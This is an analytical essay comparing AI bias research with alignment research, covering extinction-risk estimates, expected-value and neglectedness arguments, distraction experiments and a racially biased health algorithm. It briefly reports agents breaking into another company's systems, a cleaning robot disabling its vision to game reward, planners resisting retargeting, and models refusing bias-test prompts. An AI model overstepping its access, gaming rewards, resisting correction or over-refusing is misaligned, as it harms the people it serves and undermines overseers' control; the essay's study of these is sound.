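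AI Impacts, a research group that surveys machine learning researchers, asked them how likely AI is to cause extinction or similarly bad outcomes. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the median answer in its 2023 survey was 5% on three of the four wordings and 10% on the other. The group considers the finding robust because respondents answered similarly across wordings. That rules out a fluke of phrasing, but a thousand people can give consistent answers and still be wrong, and none of them has a track record of predicting extinctions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises the survey and makes the same complaint about distraction that critics had made about the pause letter.

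Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that extinction was not the main worry of the more than 4,000 AI researchers surveyed by a team at University College London. In a small poll of 103 researchers in October 2026, most saw the major dangers in how people use AI and in its effects on society, according to the Romanian site Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). In the same poll, though, 30.4% thought it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. The two answers are compatible, because a person can worry most about misuse, which they consider nearly certain, and still give extinction a 5% chance.

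Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate. He also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). Both remarks seem right, and the second should make people cautious about basing arguments on the difference between 2% and 10%.

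### Whether people can keep control

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most developed sceptical case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society, rather than to a separate species. They regard AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they think this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

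In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan agreed in their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, that people could misuse AI to do harm. They expect AI to change the economy slowly because organisations take years to adopt new tools, but they note that an attacker doesn't have to wait for others to adopt AI. They oppose extraordinary government intervention, such as restricting companies' releases before anyone has demonstrated harm. They would rather spread defences across society so that no single failure is fatal.

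The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts rapid progress, disputes six theses of *AI as Normal Technology* in its response, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Two of these theses are that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can contain the danger by controlling AI systems from outside, whatever those systems are trying to do. The disagreement about control matters more for the expected-value argument. If outside controls work even on systems that don't share their developers' aims, a failure of alignment would do limited damage, but otherwise the damage could be permanent.

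Even if the chance of extinction is only 0.1%, as Narayanan and Kapoor's readers might conclude, a project that removed a hundredth of that risk would cut it by 0.001 percentage points and save 80,000 expected lives. So a low estimate of the risk doesn't defeat the argument by itself. The sceptic also has to doubt that a typical project removes anything like a hundredth of the risk. That doubt is reasonable, because at most a hundred projects could each remove that much.

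In the summer of 2026, about 700 AI agents at OpenAI broke into another company's systems without authorisation while pursuing a task, the L.A. Times reported in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Critics can no longer dismiss the idea of agents acting together against their developers' wishes as science fiction. The break-in also happened at a leading AI company, where one would expect some of the best safeguards. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave their estimates before the break-in, so those estimates may have risen since.

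But a break-in doesn't show that people can no longer stop such systems, or that the agents wanted power for its own sake. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years at more than 10%. Yet he also described the risk from present models as low, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. His estimate depends on what later, more capable systems will do.

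Killing everyone is also much harder than breaking into computers. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* quotes Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also holds a doctorate in microbiology, saying that the physical work of engineering a virus easily goes wrong. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replies that a much smarter system could trick a person into doing that work. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that scientific claims must be falsifiable, and nobody can test a prophecy of extinction in advance. She is right about extinction itself, but researchers can test some of the steps towards it, such as whether agents exceed their instructions, which some agents did in 2026.

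The incidents make it more likely that there is a serious risk to reduce, and they give alignment researchers real failures to study. But they don't show how much any particular project will help, which is the number most needed for the calculation.

### When the numbers get too large

Bostrom also did the calculation for a civilisation that fills space with computers, where he estimated 10<sup>52</sup> future lives. He wrote that even if this estimate has only a 1% chance of being correct, cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. A reader on the effective altruism forum could not reproduce this result and posted *help me understand this expected value calculation*.

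The reader had good reason to be puzzled. Multiplying 10<sup>52</sup> by 1% and then by 10<sup>−20</sup> gives 10<sup>30</sup> lives. Bostrom's stated result, a hundred billion times a billion, is 10<sup>20</sup>, too small by a factor of ten billion. An error that large makes no difference to the conclusion, which is a good reason to distrust the method. The same reasoning would have you give your wallet to a stranger who promised to create 10<sup>52</sup> happy lives in return, since you can't be completely certain he is lying.

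One reply is that concern about AI doesn't require such numbers. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, another post on the forum, bases its argument on only a 1% chance that within a decade people will develop technology we can't be confident humanity would survive. It concludes only that AI risk deserves urgent investigation and precautions. Most people already take 1% risks of disaster seriously when they buy insurance or inspect aircraft.

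This is a good defence of worrying about AI, but it doesn't justify the comparison between two projects. Cutting the risk of extinction by 0.001 percentage points means that a project has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing extinction, and otherwise makes no difference to whether it happens. A defender can fairly reply that one vaccination is also very unlikely to prevent an epidemic, though a whole campaign may well do so. But doctors have trials showing that vaccines work. Alignment researchers have no comparable evidence that their work lowers the risk of extinction, and it is hard to see how they could get it.

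In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad makes a different complaint about the large numbers, arguing that writers have inflated the value of reducing existential risk. One way to do this is to forget that if humanity survives this century, it still has to survive the next. A model on Practical Ethics, an Oxford philosophy blog, shows the effect. Let *r* be the risk of extinction in every century and *v* the value of this century, and suppose the value grows by *v* each century, to 2*v*, 3*v* and so on. Reducing this century's risk by a fraction *f* is then worth *fv*/*r*.

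With *r* at 20%, removing all of this century's risk is worth only five times the value of this century, because humanity will probably not last long enough to enjoy most later centuries. Cutting the risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, is worth half the value of this century. These benefits are large but far smaller than 10<sup>16</sup> lives. The model is also awkward for pessimists, because the higher they put the lasting risk, the less they gain by reducing it once.

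A pessimist can answer that the danger is temporary. If people build superintelligent AI that does what they want, it might protect them from all other dangers, and *r* would fall close to zero after this century. That could be true, but it is a further prediction about AI, and Bostrom's huge totals depend on it or a similar one. The argument is stronger when it counts only people alive today, even though the numbers are smaller, because it then needs no such prediction.

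### Duties to people whom AI already wrongs

The calculation adds up lives regardless of whose they are, so it leaves out the special weight that ethics researchers give to the worst off, who may include the hospital team's patients.

Even if we give these patients extra weight and count each of the 500 lives a hundred times, the hospital team's score rises to 50,000, and the extinction project still wins with 80,000. Extinction would also kill everyone who is badly off. But the weighting would reverse the result if the project's true effect were 0.0005 points instead of 0.001, and nobody can estimate the effect precisely enough to know which figure is right.

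A stronger objection is that discrimination shouldn't be weighed against extinction at all. A lender that turns down qualified black applicants has wronged them and owes them a correction, even if the money needed to make it would do more good elsewhere. Similarly, someone who owes a neighbour $500 can't cancel the debt by giving $500 to a better cause.

The alignment researcher can reply that the duty to remedy a wrong falls on whoever is responsible for it. A graduate student who writes a thesis on deception in AI agents has not refused anyone a loan and wrongs nobody by choosing that topic. This seems right, but the lender still has its duty, and so does a company that knowingly sold it a biased model. Such a company can't excuse itself by pointing to its alignment team. The expected-value argument may therefore be good advice for the student without excusing the company, and people who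 use it should be clear about which of the two they are advising.

Emergencies can override other obligations, and a 10% chance of extinction within a decade would certainly be an emergency. Someone may break a promise to meet a friend in order to pull a child out of a river. But they may break only the promises that the rescue makes impossible to keep, and a company can usually fix bias in a lending model and work on alignment in the same year.

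### Whether bias could help cause a collapse

The argument so far has treated discrimination and extinction as separate outcomes, but the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh thinks they may be connected. Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. A decisive catastrophe results from a sudden large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions weaken society over the years until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

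Her example is set in 2040. People can't tell real recordings from fakes, criminals break into household devices, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Already unstable markets collapse, people who no longer trust their governments riot, and countries drift into war because they are too busy with their own troubles to cooperate. Each problem makes the others worse, although none would have been fatal alone.

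Kasirzadeh acknowledges that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity going extinct, but she replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 became a global emergency. The pandemic shows that crises can spread fast, but it is weaker evidence that societies can't recover from them, since societies recovered from the pandemic. She sees no inherent reason to consider the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one, but she doesn't estimate the probability of either.

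If Kasirzadeh is right that AI could cause such a collapse, people who make the expected-value argument can no longer assume that all work on present harms is irrelevant to extinction. But work on bias may still be irrelevant. She notes that not all social risks have existential implications, and discrimination appears only briefly in her scenario, when AI systems used for surveillance also profile people unfairly and deepen existing inequalities.

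Removing the discrimination would make the world of 2040 less unjust, but it probably wouldn't prevent the collapse. If the AI systems treated every group alike, the cyberattack would still cut off the power, the markets would still crash, and people would still distrust what they saw and heard. A surveillance system can also frighten people into silence while treating all of them equally.

A supporter could give bias a larger role in the story. Suppose automated systems keep denying one ethnic group jobs and benefits, and its members stop trusting the state. When an epidemic or a blackout comes, they ignore official instructions, and the emergency gets out of control. This could happen, and distrust between groups has made real emergencies worse. But societies with severe and open discrimination have lasted for generations, so discrimination alone seldom brings down a society, let alone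 the whole world. For the story to work, the biased systems would also have to add a lot to the distrust that already exists.

Political breakdown is a more promising route. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts see about a 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. Those who expected more cited surveillance, censorship and repression. A government that uses AI to persecute a minority discriminates on purpose, so better training data won't stop it. Bias research might help outsiders prove what the government is doing, but the main remedies would be political.

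Bias may therefore be one of the causes, but usually a minor one that others could replace. Someone who wanted to prevent an accumulative catastrophe would probably start with cybersecurity and the power grid.

### What larger stakes can prove

A researcher with good reason to think an alignment project will lower the chance of extinction by more than a few millionths of a percentage point can reasonably choose the project over the hospital model. The argument supports no more than this priority claim. The claim depends on an estimate that nobody can check, so someone who makes a different guess is not being foolish or callous.

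The claim that bias research is irrelevant to preventing extinction needs separate evidence, because the size of a catastrophe doesn't show which research would help prevent it. Large stakes make it more important to look at what bias researchers have found. If a study of a biased hiring model led to a method that cut the chance of extinction by 0.001 percentage points, the study would save 80,000 lives in expectation by the same calculation. People who accept Bostrom's reasoning would then have ignored a very valuable study because it was about bias.

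## Whether bias research is already well supplied, and whether the two compete

Even with no idea how likely extinction is, an alignment researcher can argue that bias research already has plenty of people. Effective altruists would describe this in terms of neglectedness, meaning how few people work on a problem and how little money it receives. If two problems are equally serious, it is usually better to work on the more neglected one.

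### What one more researcher adds

The reason is diminishing returns. The first people to study a problem tend to take the easiest and most useful questions, leaving the harder ones for later arrivals. A common simplification is that every doubling of the workforce solves the same share of the problem. On that assumption, going from 10 researchers to 20 achieves as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, so each newcomer to the larger field adds a hundredth as much on average.

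Let *S* be the size of the problem, *n* the number of people already working on it, and *k* how easily research makes progress on it. Progress grows with the logarithm of *n*, whose slope is 1/*n*, so one more researcher adds about *k* × *S*/*n* to that progress.

Suppose problem A does 1,000 units of harm and has 2,000 researchers, while problem B does 100 units of harm and has 50. If both are equally easy to work on, an extra researcher adds 0.5*k* on A and 2*k* on B. The extra researcher therefore does four times as much good on B, even though B is a tenth of the size. This advantage disappears once 150 more people join B, since 100/200 is also 0.5.

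Real fields follow this formula only loosely. In a very new field, people may spend years building datasets and methods before anyone gets results, so returns can rise before they fall. The value of *k* also differs between problems. If Clark was right that bias is easier to work on than many long-term dangers, bias has the higher *k*.

The formula also shows that crowding matters little when the stakes are very unequal. Someone who considers extinction a thousand times as large a problem as bias should choose alignment unless it has more than a thousand times as many researchers, which nobody thinks it has, or a much lower *k*. Crowding matters more to people who think the two problems are closer in size, so they need to know which field is larger.

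### Counting papers

Roytburg and Miller's collection of conference papers includes 2,874 that use only safety terms and 2,959 that use only ethics terms. By this count, the two fields are about the same size.

But they define safety very broadly. The 114 safety terms include "testing", "validation", "out-of-distribution" and "explainability", and the language model that checked the matches used a definition of AI safety that included robustness. A paper on recognising road signs in fog could count as safety, even if it has nothing to do with AI escaping human control. The ethics terms are also broad, and include copyright, deepfakes and job automation, so many of the 2,959 papers probably aren't about bias. We therefore can't tell from the similar totals whether more people study discrimination or loss of control.

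The choice of conferences probably inflates the share of ethics papers. FAccT and AIES supplied 1,349 of the 6,442 papers, while the one specialist conference chosen for safety supplied 112, and much safety research never goes to a conference. But the search terms probably reduce the share of ethics papers, because they missed 20% of a small test set of ethics papers and only about 9% of the safety papers. It is unclear which error is larger.

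*How much of ML research is about AI safety* gives a stricter count for safety alone. It used a language model to classify 55,794 papers accepted at three major machine learning conferences since 2019 by their titles and abstracts, and it counted fairness and general reliability separately. It found 9 safety papers in 2019, or 0.3% of that year's papers, and 999 in 2026, or 8.3%, though one of the three conferences had not yet met in 2026.

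So an alignment researcher who decided in 2019 that hardly anyone was working on safety was right about these conferences, but should now reconsider. Most of the growth has come from people outside the dedicated safety organisations. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers whose full text was available had a known connection to such an organisation or to one of its funders.

Some safety topics are still very small. Of the 2,328 safety papers across all years, 657 were about interpretability (methods for finding out what happens inside a model) and 298 about adversarial robustness, but only 34 were about scheming and deception. Just 9 were about control, which aims to limit the damage an untrustworthy system can do. Researchers often publish that kind of work elsewhere, so these figures understate it. Even so, a student choosing between a thesis on deceptive agents and one on hiring models should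 compare those two topics, because the size of AI safety as a whole is a poor guide to either. The count also doesn't measure how many of the papers reduce the risk of extinction. The people who made it considered scoring papers on this, but found that language models judged it poorly and that human judgements could conflict.

### Counting people and money

Papers are an indirect measure of effort, and a direct count of staff is available only for safety. In a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one member estimated that AI safety had grown from about 400 full-time workers in 2022 to about 1,100. Roughly 600 of them did technical research, and 500 did policy, advocacy and related work. If the problem's size and difficulty had not changed, the formula implies that a newcomer in 2025 would add only 36% as much as one in 2022.

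The estimate covers only people at organisations known for safety, so it misses researchers elsewhere. A commenter from the Center for Human-Compatible AI also objected that the centre had about 18 technical safety workers, not the 10 listed. But the list includes the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, at 15 people each, which another analysis on the same forum treats as AI ethics organisations. The estimate could therefore count bias researchers at either institute as alignment staff, making alignment look better staffed than it is.

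Roytburg and Miller's list of authors is the nearest thing to a staff count for ethics. They found 9,634 people who had used only safety terms, 7,264 who had used only ethics terms and 3,792 who had used both. They counted someone who helped with one paper in six years the same as someone who worked on the subject every day, which partly explains why their number of safety authors is almost nine times the forum post's number of full-time safety workers.

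The funding figures for safety are newer than those for bias. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, announced its largest AI safety grant so far in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*: $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. *SFF 2025 Funding by Cause Area*, which sorts the 89 organisations recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, puts AI's share of the funding at $34 million, or 86%.

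*AI Safety Funder Bulletin* reports that Longview, which advises large donors, directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice its 2024 figure, and that Macroscopic Ventures plans to donate $100 million in 2026. Some of the bulletin's other 2026 figures are guesses made by doubling the total for the first half of the year, which would be much too high if a few large grants came early. Its 2025 total of about $1 billion for Coefficient Giving covers all of that funder's causes, not just AI safety.

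The best figures on funding for work on present harms come from a forum analysis from late 2023. It lists eleven grants from the Ford and MacArthur foundations to the Algorithmic Justice League (founded by Buolamwini), DAIR (Gebru's research institute), and AI for the People.

| Funding | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving to Resolution | Alignment research | $160 million |
| Longview, 2025 | AI safety | Over $60 million |
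| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025 | AI | $34 million |
| Ten American philanthropies, pledge of November 2023 | Present harms from AI | Over $200 million, no timeline |
| Ford and MacArthur, eleven grants, 2019–2023 | Three AI ethics organisations | $6.8 million |

The Resolution grant alone is about 24 times as large as the eleven ethics grants combined. The $200 million pledge is bigger, but it covers many problems besides bias, and the donors could spread it over any number of years.

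Lists of philanthropic grants leave out spending by universities, government science agencies and companies. An employer that uses a hiring model has a legal reason to pay for a bias audit, whether or not philanthropists fund work on bias. Total spending on bias could therefore exceed total spending on alignment. The claim that bias is the more crowded field is unproven, and it is probably now false for philanthropic money.

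### Whether people can worry about both

Even if neither field is crowded, one might gain only at the other's expense. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe the divide as a struggle over scarce resources, including public attention and funding. Some people in alignment think bias takes up attention that should go to loss of control, and critics of AI safety make the opposite complaint. *Big bang, low bar* replies to a well-known example, a 2023 *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI already poses risks.

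Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the critics' complaint on the public in three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years or how much they would matter. Only the third experiment included all three ratings.

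As expected, the headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted *P* |
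|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The adjusted *P* values account for the many hypotheses in each experiment, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant. Only one of the seven changes is a fall, and it narrowly missed significance. If that had been the only experiment, the critics could reasonably have claimed some support. But when Hoes and Gilardi asked about impact again with more people, the ratings rose slightly. A rough calculation from that result suggests any true fall was probably smaller than 0.2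 points out of 10.

So a handful of alarming headlines doesn't make people noticeably less worried about present harms. Newspapers could still distract people in a way the experiments can't detect. The control group read nothing, so the extinction headlines didn't replace other stories. In a real newspaper, an editor who runs a story about extinction may drop one about a biased lending model that would have worried readers. Years of coverage might also have effects that five headlines don't.

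*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a LessWrong post written from the existential-risk side, goes too far when it concludes from the experiments that the distraction claim "simply is not true." *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) more carefully treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals and leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

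Participants also thought that AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. But "immediate harms" included misinformation and job losses as well as bias, and public worry about a problem doesn't mean that enough people are researching it. These results therefore don't show that bias already gets enough attention, though an alignment researcher might read them that way.

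### Searches, followers and a survey of 82 people

The forum analysis that lists the foundation grants also covers what happened after existential risk became big news in the spring of 2023. Its author works in AI governance and acknowledges that he is closer to the existential-risk camp. He examined new policies, Google searches, Twitter followers and funding, and compared the situation with environmentalism. AI ethics advocates gained followers at least as fast as before, and the Algorithmic Justice League received its largest Ford grant, $1.33 million over three years.

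He used a statistical model of the search data to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in other topics, after allowing for general interest in AI. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches for "algorithmic bias" rose by 0.2, but the 95% interval ran from −0.03 to 0.39, so the true effect could be zero. Searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3 and searches for copyright fell by 0.3.

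He names copyright as the one possible case of distraction among present harms, but his table contains another. Searches for "AI ethics" fell by 0.1, with an interval from −0.24 to −0.02. The fall is small, and one or two stray results are to be expected with 14 topics. A bigger problem is the model's assumption that no hidden cause affects both kinds of search. A popular documentary about AI could easily lead people to search for both extinction and bias, and the model would then count interest in one as a cause of interest in the other. The author calls this weak evidence.

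Another forum member surveyed 82 people for a course project and found that those who worried more about AI safety also tended to worry more about AI bias. The correlation was *r* = .28, so differences in one concern account for about 8% of the differences in the other. Because the sample was small, the true correlation could be anywhere from about .07 to .47. A positive correlation also doesn't rule out competition between the two causes, since anxious people may worry about both but still have limited time for activism.

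More usefully, the survey tested both directions, asking some respondents to think about safety first and others about bias first. Neither order reduced concern about the other problem, and people who started with safety were more supportive of policies against bias. This is the only direct test here of alignment researchers' fear that attention to bias crowds out concern about loss of control. The result counts slightly against that fear, but with perhaps 40 people in each group, the survey could easily have missed a moderate effect.

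### The distraction argument in parts

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) draw on articles and interviews to reconstruct the critics' argument that talk of existential risk distracts from the real harms of today's AI. The first premise is that such talk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, allows companies to steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to focus on future AI in their bills. The second is that if such talk has these effects, it distracts from those harms.

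Swoboda and colleagues mainly attack the first premise. They grant that investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion, but think ChatGPT explains both the investment and much of the worry. Executives in other industries were also prominent in policy debates, usually playing risks down. Companies still respond to present harms when their reputation is at stake. When Google's image generator produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures, Google's chief executive called them unacceptable and took the feature offline. California's governor also signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes, and vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

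The veto is weaker evidence than it looks, because legislators had already spent time writing and debating the catastrophic-risk bill. Showing that this took time away from a bill on discrimination would require evidence about what else they would have done, and neither side offers any.

Swoboda and colleagues dispute the second premise, arguing that attention and resources aren't always zero-sum, since regulating present harms may also reduce existential risk. They concede that there could be some distraction. For example, a developer worried about bias might clean the training data, while one worried about extinction might consider that useless. They conclude that the claim is largely unsupported.

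Part of their evidence is the same forum analysis of searches and funding, so the two works don't provide independent support. One author also works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, though that doesn't make the argument wrong. Their reconstruction is easier to attack than it needs to be. A critic can drop all four effects and argue that money and staff are limited, that existential risk takes some of them, and that they would otherwise have gone to work on present harms. The last claim is the doubtful one, and alignment researchers need the same kind of claim when they complain about bias research.

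### Grants, staff and legislators' time

Survey respondents can give both problems 9 out of 10, whereas foundations have to divide a limited budget. But a limited budget alone doesn't put bias and alignment in competition. If Coefficient Giving had not funded Resolution, the $160 million might well have gone to biosecurity or global health. Manifund's list of funders mentions Coefficient Giving's largest ever grant to the Against Malaria Foundation, made in August 2026. Likewise, if Ford had not funded the Algorithmic Justice League, it probably wouldn't have given the money to alignment researchers.

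Competition is more likely where the same budget covers both problems. Suppose an AI company has one team of ten people to test a model in the three weeks before its release. An extra week on discrimination in hiring means one week less on whether the model deceives its users, and vice versa. The best evidence of competition in either direction would be what happens inside such teams, which public surveys and search statistics can't reveal.

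Governments are somewhere in between. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses while existential risk was in the news. The British AI Safety Summit a few days later gave such harms less attention. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth combined democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that other international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with present harms, which is a sensible division of labour if those bodies do the work.

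Sometimes the policies themselves conflict. A commenter on the survey pointed out that some analysts wanted to prevent a race by having only a few companies build advanced AI, while people worried about present harms have good reason to oppose such a concentration of power. More staff or a longer parliamentary session wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

Almost all of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, before the large alignment grants and the break-in by OpenAI's agents. Fear of extinction may compete more strongly with other concerns now that there is more funding and better examples to support it. A foundation that funds both kinds of work could help settle the question by publishing which proposals it rejected each year and why.

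Bias research and alignment research compete for an individual researcher's time, whatever foundations and governments do. A doctoral student who spends four years studying hiring models can't spend those years studying deceptive agents. The student therefore has good reason to compare *k* × *S*/*n* for the two topics, while a government can fund both theses.

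## Whether bias is a different kind of failure from loss of control

The doctoral student's choice matters most if a thesis on hiring models would teach nothing about deceptive agents. People who hold the irrelevance claim believe exactly that. Their strongest technical argument is that bias and loss of control are different kinds of failure, and it has four premises:

1. A biased system makes errors or copies its data, but it doesn't pursue a goal against its operators.
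2. People can observe its failures after deployment and correct them.
3. Better models and ordinary commercial pressure will fix those failures anyway.
4. The methods that fix them would not work on a system that conceals its aims.

If all four premises are true, bias research is a sensible way to fix lending models and a waste of time for anyone worried about an AI takeover. But they support different claims. If bias persisted in better models, for example, people would have more reason to study it, even though it might still be unrelated to loss of control.

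### The patients who cost too little

Some American health systems give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing and more appointments. The extra care is expensive, so they use commercial algorithms to pick the patients who need it most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of these algorithms at a large academic hospital, using the records of 6,079 black patients and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. Outsiders rarely see how such products work, but these researchers had the algorithm's inputs, its predictions and the target its developers had trained it on.

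The algorithm gave each patient a risk score. The hospital automatically put forward for the programme anyone above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8, so a black patient had to be sicker to get the same score.

The algorithm didn't use race. It was biased because the developers, who wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost the following year. Sicker people usually cost more, but among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white ones. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for this gap, including poverty, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors.

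The algorithm would have looked fair to anyone who checked it against its own target, the cost of care. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

Suppose two patients have the same illnesses, but next year the white patient's care will cost $10,000 and the black patient's will cost $8,200. A programme admits anyone whose predicted cost is above $9,000. If its algorithm predicts costs perfectly, the programme will admit the white patient and reject the black patient. With a less accurate algorithm, it might admit both by chance, so improving the algorithm's accuracy would make the black patient's exclusion more reliable.

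Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new models in the same way to predict different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The model trained on flare-ups was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the model trained on cost.

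News reports usually said that removing the bias would raise the black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The higher figure comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker black patients below it until the patients being swapped were equally ill. The simulation used the illnesses patients actually had, which aren't known when a model makes its predictions, so 26.7% is a better guide to the share a retrained model can achieve. The trade publication HealthExec reported that retraining the algorithm on a combination of health and cost reduced the bias by 84%.

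### From medical costs to a robot's camera

Alignment researchers call a badly chosen proxy objective "reward misspecification". Amodei and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that switches off its own vision so that it won't find any messes. The health algorithm went wrong in much the same way. Its designers chose a proxy for their goal, and the system then did well on the proxy while failing at the goal.

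| Step | Health algorithm | Cleaning robot |
|---|---|---|
| What people want | Help for the sickest patients | A clean office |
| What they measure | Next year's medical costs | Whether the robot sees any mess |
| Why this seems reasonable | Sick patients usually cost more | In a clean office there is no mess to see |
| How measure and goal come apart | Black patients get less care for the same illnesses | The robot switches off its vision |
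| What the usual check shows | Accurate predictions for both races | Full reward |

So it is misleading to say that a biased system merely makes errors. The health algorithm made hardly any by the standard its developers gave it. But the developers had chosen a bad proxy objective, the mistake alignment researchers worry about in far more powerful systems.

The cleaning robot dates from 2016, so an alignment researcher could fairly say that the idea wasn't new in 2019. But the robot was imaginary, while Obermeyer and colleagues measured how a proxy in actual use affected patients. They also found that the mistake had survived expert review. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted costs, which was the same faulty target. This suggests that outside evaluators may not catch a badly specified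 objective.

The two cases first differ in the fourth row of the table. Black patients were already getting less care before anyone built the algorithm, and the algorithm reproduced that gap from the records. The robot creates the gap itself, by doing something that makes its measurements wrong. Once an algorithm predicts costs perfectly, it can't get any better at its task, and its bias can't grow beyond the gap in actual costs. But a robot that gets better at planning may keep finding tricks that nobody thought of.

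The health algorithm also didn't resist correction. When the researchers changed the target, the new model predicted the new target. A system that plans ahead might resist such a change, because it would earn less of its present reward if people gave it a different one. Alignment researchers fear this resistance most, and they can't learn about it from the health study. The premise is therefore right that a biased algorithm has no goal of its own, but a bad target can still be the cause of both a biased algorithm and a dangerous agent.

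### What a single decision can't reveal

The second premise is that people can observe bias once a system is in use, but usually nobody can see it in a single decision. A lender can refuse an applicant for many legitimate reasons, and the applicant doesn't know whether the lender would have approved a white person with the same finances.

The hospital's doctors could see much more than that, including information from each patient's medical record, and they could enrol people whom the algorithm had scored too low. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were black. If the hospital had picked patients at random within each score level, the figure would have been 18.3%, and chance could easily explain the difference. If it had picked the patients predicted to have the most illnesses at each level, the figure would have been 26.9%. The doctors, who considered patients one at a time, corrected very little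 of the bias.

An auditor who looks at many decisions together can do better, but needs a lot of them. Suppose a lender approves 50% of white applicants and 45% of equally qualified black applicants. To have an 80% chance of detecting this gap at the usual 5% significance level, the auditor needs about 1,560 applicants from each group, which a small lender might take years to receive. The auditor also has to know the applicants' race and compare the right quantities. An auditor who compared predicted and actual costs at the hospital would have found no problem, however many patients they included.

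Language models can make bias even harder to observe by refusing to answer, which leaves researchers with no answers to compare across groups. *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (Hirota, Boone and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in models that accept both images and text. Older tests show a model a photograph of a person and ask, for example, whether the person is a CEO or a secretary. Developers have since trained many models to decline these questions. On one of the older tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused every prompt in the sample and GPT-5 refused 83%.

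Hirota and colleagues instead attached a photo of a face, presented as the user's own, and asked the model for a story about an imaginary person. The model stopped refusing, but its stories were biased. Characters were more often mechanics when the user looked male and nurses when the user looked female. No one who received a story about a nurse would have had reason to complain, and the researchers could see the pattern only because they had collected stories for 500 photos from each group.

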